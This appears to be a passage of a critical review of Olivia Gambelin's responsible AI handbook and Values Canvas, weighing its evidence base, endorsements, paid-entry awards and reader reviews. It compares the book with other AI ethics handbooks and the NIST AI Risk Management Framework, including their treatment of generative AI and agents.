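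Gambelin's canvas addresses part of this problem. It covers a whole organization, and its Process pillar calls for the policies and checkpoints that many users of the Data Ethics Canvas lacked. Two of those users had built their own versions with compulsory follow-up, and one of these led to strict requirements to act on any concern a team identified. But a manager can complete either canvas in a meeting and change nothing, and both depend on someone with the authority and knowledge to carry the work forward. Worth and colleagues cite Gambelin's earlier article, *Brave*, on the burden this dependence places on individuals.

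Several of the users also found that workshops of one to three hours were too short for a proper assessment, particularly for working out what to do next. Gambelin's *Workshops* page offers sessions of 90 minutes, half a day or a full day. The shortest might be long enough to introduce the canvas, but hardly long enough to fill it in well. The same page advertises a workshop on adopting AI as "de-risking the failure rate by up to 28%". Elsewhere, Gambelin attributes that figure to research on responsible AI practices in general, so it doesn't show what one workshop can achieve.

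In the interviews, Worth and colleagues also found that their canvas was mainly useful to organizations at an early stage of adoption. One user whose work had moved on to formal risk assessments and controls no longer needed what they called "fun discovery kind of activities" and kept the canvas only for occasional reference. Gambelin's canvas may well follow the same pattern, helping most in the first year, when a company does not know what it lacks, and less once the company has filled in the boxes and needs to judge the quality of their contents.

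In *Ethics-by-Design Canvas*, Berney, Hardebolle and colleagues (2025) present another visual template, meant to keep teams on digital projects from overlooking ethical problems altogether.

### Staff who think it does not apply to them

Most of the people in those interviews had chosen to care about ethics, but a company also has to reach employees who haven't. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues sat in on meetings and interviewed data scientists at one organization, and found that they considered responsible AI irrelevant to their work. People who hold this view tend to treat checklists and templates as bureaucracy.

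The researchers tried to reach them with "sticky stories", accounts of unexpected harm from machine learning written to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant to the reader's work. They used an AI system to produce the stories in quantity, then had both people and language models check them for these qualities. In a study with 29 practitioners, those who read sticky stories spent significantly longer looking for possible harms than those who read ordinary ones, recognized a wider range of harms and reflected on them more deeply.

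The study was small, and it measured how people thought about harm, not whether they built a better product. Still, it exposes a weakness in relying on targets and rewards for motivation. A data scientist who believes fairness has nothing to do with her model will meet a fairness target in the quickest way she can find, which may well be ticking a box, so she first needs to see how her model could hurt someone.

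Gambelin's fairness workshop could easily include this. Nahar and colleagues say practitioners have grown numb to the widely reported scandals, so the lender would do better to open with a harm that its own staff had not thought of, such as a model that turns down people returning from long sick leave because it treats the gap in their earnings as a sign of unreliability.

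## How was the book received, and how does it compare with other handbooks?

Nobody has published a trial of the Values Canvas, so a manager deciding whether to use the book has to rely on other people's opinions. Most of the praise comes from people whom Gambelin or her publisher chose to quote, or from competitions that charge an entry fee. The few ordinary readers who have commented on the book liked it, with reservations.

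### Endorsements

The only entry under "Reviews" on Kogan Page's catalogue page is an endorsement from Geoff Schaefer, head of responsible AI at the American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. Publishers use endorsements to help sell books, so they print only favorable ones. Schaefer calls the book "important and necessary" and describes the Values Canvas as one of the few frameworks he has seen that make responsible AI "more practical rather than more abstract". In the longer version on Gambelin's website, he also calls the canvas "worth its weight in gold".

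His opinion carries some weight because someone in his job presumably sees many frameworks, but he does not say whether he has used this one, or with what results.

Gambelin's website carries two more endorsements. Patrick Bangert, a senior vice president at the technology consultancy Searce, recommends the book to managers and AI practitioners. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Responsible AI Institute, which promotes the subject, praises the book's "tangible guidance". All three endorsers work in or near the field, so they can recognize good advice, but they also benefit when more companies take an interest in responsible AI.

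### Awards

Kogan Page's *Awards* page credits the book with three prizes:

- Independent Press Award 2025, winner in Technology
- Axiom Business Book Awards 2025, bronze medal in Emerging Trends / AI
- Foreword INDIES 2024, bronze in Science & Technology

It was also a finalist in the business technology categories of the American Book Fest awards in 2024 and the International Book Awards in 2025. The Axiom Business Book Awards (2025) and Foreword's page for the book both list it as a medallist. For the Independent Press Award and the two finalist places, the only source is the publisher, but there is no particular reason to doubt it.

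Authors or publishers enter their own books in these competitions and pay for each category. For the 2025 medals, the Axiom Awards (2024) charged $79 to $99, depending on how early the entry arrived. Foreword Reviews' *Win a Book Award* page lists $99 to $119 for the first category for books published in 2026. The Independent Press Award's *Book Camp* guide from 2023 lists $125, plus $75 for each further category. These fees are ordinary for this kind of prize, but they mean that the judges compare only books that someone paid to enter. Foreword also excludes the five largest American publishers, and the Independent Press Award sends their books to a sister competition.

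Axiom announced over 200 entrants in 2025 and awarded more than 100 medals, so the odds of winning one can be good. In Gambelin's category, the gold went to a book about well-being in the age of AI and the silver to one about designing technology with the Global South in mind. Neither is a handbook on responsible AI, so the bronze is weak evidence of how hers compares with its direct rivals.

Axiom's judges score content, originality, design and production quality, and Foreword gives each finalist to one librarian and one bookseller. These judges can tell whether a book is clear and well made, but not whether a bank that followed it would treat its loan applicants any better.

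### Readers' reviews

Five people have posted written reviews on two websites for readers, including one who posted the same review on both. NetGalley's *Member Reviews* come from people who get free advance copies in exchange for an opinion. One NetGalley reviewer found the book free of jargon and easy for a layperson to follow. Another thought it good for someone at an early stage but "maybe not quite right" for a person with more than twenty years in digital work at companies like Microsoft.

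Elizabeth Harrin, who posted on both sites, had expected a book for practitioners and found one for executives. She still called it very interesting and liked its point that a company can't just hand someone a tool and expect them to put it into practice. The word "implement" in the subtitle may have led her to expect a practitioner's book, though NetGalley's listing gives the intended audience as senior management and above. Her review suggests that Bangert was optimistic in recommending the book to practitioners.

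The book has eleven ratings on Goodreads, averaging about 3.5 stars out of five. Six readers gave it four or five stars, three gave it three, and two gave it two. A reviewer called BookCrazy found it well organized and comprehensive but "somewhat repetitive and theoretical at times", and decided it was not for them.

The most revealing review is by a reader named John, who says he wrote it for the Foreword INDIES, where the book won bronze. He credits Gambelin's frameworks with helping companies see where they fall short, but says the book at times feels "a bit like a sales pitch" for responsible AI and for her own method. He also found copy-editing errors, and every third page of his copy was still sealed to the next.

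We can't conclude much about the book's quality from eleven ratings, and people who request a free book about AI ethics are probably well disposed to the subject. The reviewers do agree that beginners and executives are most likely to be satisfied, and that people who already do this work may want more detail. This helps explain why Schaefer calls the canvas practical while BookCrazy finds the book theoretical. An executive may consider a plan for assigning budgets and duties practical, whereas an engineer would still need to know what specific tasks to do.

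### The missing critics

There seems to be no full review of the book in a newspaper, an academic journal or a professional body's publication, although a web search could have missed an obscure one. The closest thing to independent coverage is Publishers Weekly's *The AI Conundrum* (2024), a roundup of business books about AI that appeared three weeks before Gambelin's came out. Its two sentences on her book summarise her advice to leaders on building a strategy, balancing risk against innovation, and keeping bias out of data and the staff who manage it, but they don't evaluate the book. The roundup also quotes the magazine's favourable review of David De Cremer's *The AI-Savvy Leader*, so its editors were willing to review books of this type.

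This is common for business handbooks and doesn't count against this one, but it leaves unchecked what a knowledgeable reviewer would assess: whether the case studies are accurate, whether Gambelin reports research fairly, and whether her technical chapter is sound. Professional bodies do publish criticism of this kind. Swapan Bhattacharyya, reviewing for the IEEE Professional Communication Society, warmly praised a handbook on machine learning but also wanted references to current engineering standards and a place to download its code.

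Even the list of case studies is worth checking, because the Goodreads description lists IBM where Kogan Page now lists Rolls-Royce. Most likely the selection changed before publication and nobody updated the older description.

### Three other handbooks

Reid Blackman, a former philosophy professor, published *Ethical Machines* in 2022. Like Gambelin, he sells companies advice on AI ethics and writes mainly for executives.

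Qinghua Lu and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, wrote *Responsible AI: Best Practices for Creating Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023), which has the same main title as Gambelin's book and is easily mistaken for it. It centres on a catalogue of patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems in software design or management.

*The AI Dilemma* (Powell and Kleiner, 2023) offers seven principles for responsible technology, four about AI systems and three about the organizations that make them.

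| Book | Main readers | Main tool | Basis for ethical judgments | Law | Technical detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambelin | Senior managers | Values Canvas | Values the company selects and tests | Mostly left to specialists | Light |
| Blackman | Executives | Ethics statement and committee | Philosophical argument | Discussed where it affects ethical risk | Light, with clear explanations |
| Lu and colleagues | Technologists and decision-makers | Pattern catalogue | Published AI ethics principles | Part of industry-level governance | Heavy |
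| Powell and Kleiner | Business leaders and general readers | Seven principles | Risk to people, seen from several sides | Discussed as a force on companies | Light |

To see the differences more clearly, suppose a lender discovers that its model turns down creditworthy applicants from one group more often than those from another.

With Gambelin's method, the lender would return to its definition of fairness and then look on the canvas for the gap that allowed the problem. The method is less helpful if two directors disagree about what fairness requires, because the company has to settle on a definition and gets little help in showing that one is better than another.

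Blackman is stronger here. He begins by attacking the idea that ethics is merely subjective, and argues that people can have better and worse reasons for an ethical view. A company could therefore choose its values carefully and still be wrong about them, which is relevant to Ben Byford's question to Gambelin about companies that build a strategy on bad values. Blackman also wants a company's ethics statement to spell out what it will never do because of each value, which would rule out most of the slogans Gambelin complains about. He recommends a committee that includes people trained in ethics for the hard cases.

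Blackman has less to offer a company that wants ideas for products, because he distinguishes "AI for good" from "AI for not bad" and writes about the second. Gambelin's book differs in its innovation approach, and managers who need to win over a sales department will probably find it more useful.

Lu and colleagues would have the lender's engineers work on the system itself. Their table of contents lists techniques for fairness, privacy and explainability. They also cover the software around a model, which matters because a lender could correct the model and still feed it faulty data from another system. The book is also meant for managers, with patterns that range from a single team to the whole industry. But it assumes readers can follow a discussion of software architecture, and many of Gambelin's readers would give up on it.

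Powell and Kleiner pay the most attention to power. They compare the views of engineers, businesspeople, government officials and activists, and expect them to conflict. Their principles include giving people control of their own data and letting staff report problems without fear of reprisal. Protecting staff in this way fills a gap in the fairness workshop, where an employee might know what is wrong with the loan model but keep quiet to protect her career. However, a manager planning the next quarter would have much more to work out with their seven principles than with Gambelin's nine boxes.

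A company with no responsible AI programme could reasonably start with Gambelin's book, then buy Blackman's for the people who will have to argue about difficult cases. If the company builds its own AI, its engineers need the book by Lu and colleagues, or a similar one, regardless of which book the executives read.

*Governing the Machine* (2025), by Ray Eitel-Porter, Paul Dongha and Miriam Vogel, is a substantial newer handbook for the same readers as Gambelin's, and it starts from governance and risk. Dongha has led responsible AI at NatWest, a large bank and one of the companies in Gambelin's case studies.

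### A free official alternative

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is free and voluntary, and organizations of any size or country can use it. NIST divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies, assign responsibility and build a culture that takes risk seriously.
- Map: establish what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect.
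- Measure: test and track the risks.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, act on them and keep watching after launch.

Under these functions, NIST lists 72 outcomes that an organization should aim for, and a companion playbook suggests ways to reach them. NIST also describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy and fairness. A company that uses the framework starts with NIST's list of concerns, whereas Gambelin has the company choose a few of its own.

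Her approach has advantages. Employees can remember three values more easily than 72 outcomes, and values can also prompt new products. NIST deliberately does not say how much risk is acceptable, so the lender could measure and properly document the gap between its two groups of applicants and still not know whether two percentage points is tolerable. A company that has thought hard about what it means by fairness is better prepared to decide.

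The main thing the values-first method leaves out is checking. NIST wants organizations to include people who did not build a system in assessing it, to record what they could not measure, and to have a way to switch off a system that doesn't work as intended. A manager could fit all of these into the canvas under Process and Technology, but would have to know to add them. NIST's recommendations are also harder to satisfy with good intentions, because a team needs test results to show it has met them.

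Companies that choose their own values also risk leaving out an inconvenient one. A company that picks transparency and innovation might never consider safety, which it would find on NIST's list. But official lists are also subject to politics. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. A firm that had adopted fairness because the government recommended it would then have had more reason to reconsider than a firm that had worked out its own reasons.

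The two methods fit together quite well. The lender could use Gambelin's to decide what it owes its applicants and NIST's to check whether it is meeting those obligations.

### Generative AI and agents

None of Gambelin's fourteen chapter titles mentions generative AI, agents or the law. She wrote after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and discusses generative AI in interviews, so the chapters may well cover it, but she did not organize the book around it. Blackman's book came out four months before ChatGPT and could not have dealt with the rush that followed. The books by Powell and Kleiner and by Lu and colleagues came out in the year after ChatGPT's release, when companies had barely begun to find out what could go wrong.

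NIST published a supplement on generative AI in July 2024, a month after Gambelin's book appeared. It lists twelve risks that such systems create or make worse, including confidently stated falsehoods and leaks of personal data, and suggests about 200 actions in response. For a company that mainly uses AI for chatbots, this free document is more specific than any of the four books.

Agents are a harder test for the four books, which all came out before agents were common in business. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as looking up an order, changing it and issuing a refund, with little or no human direction. Gambelin's general advice still applies, because a retailer with a good definition of privacy can tell its engineers that a refund agent should not read a customer's old conversations. Putting that into practice requires narrow permissions, a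 record of everything the agent does, and a person who can stop it.

Lu and colleagues come closest to this with patterns for recording a system's behaviour and handing control back to people. Members of their research group later published a separate catalogue of patterns for agents. Managers who want something less technical can use the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's government released for free in January 2026. It covers limiting what an agent may do, making named people accountable for it, and preparing the staff who will work with it.
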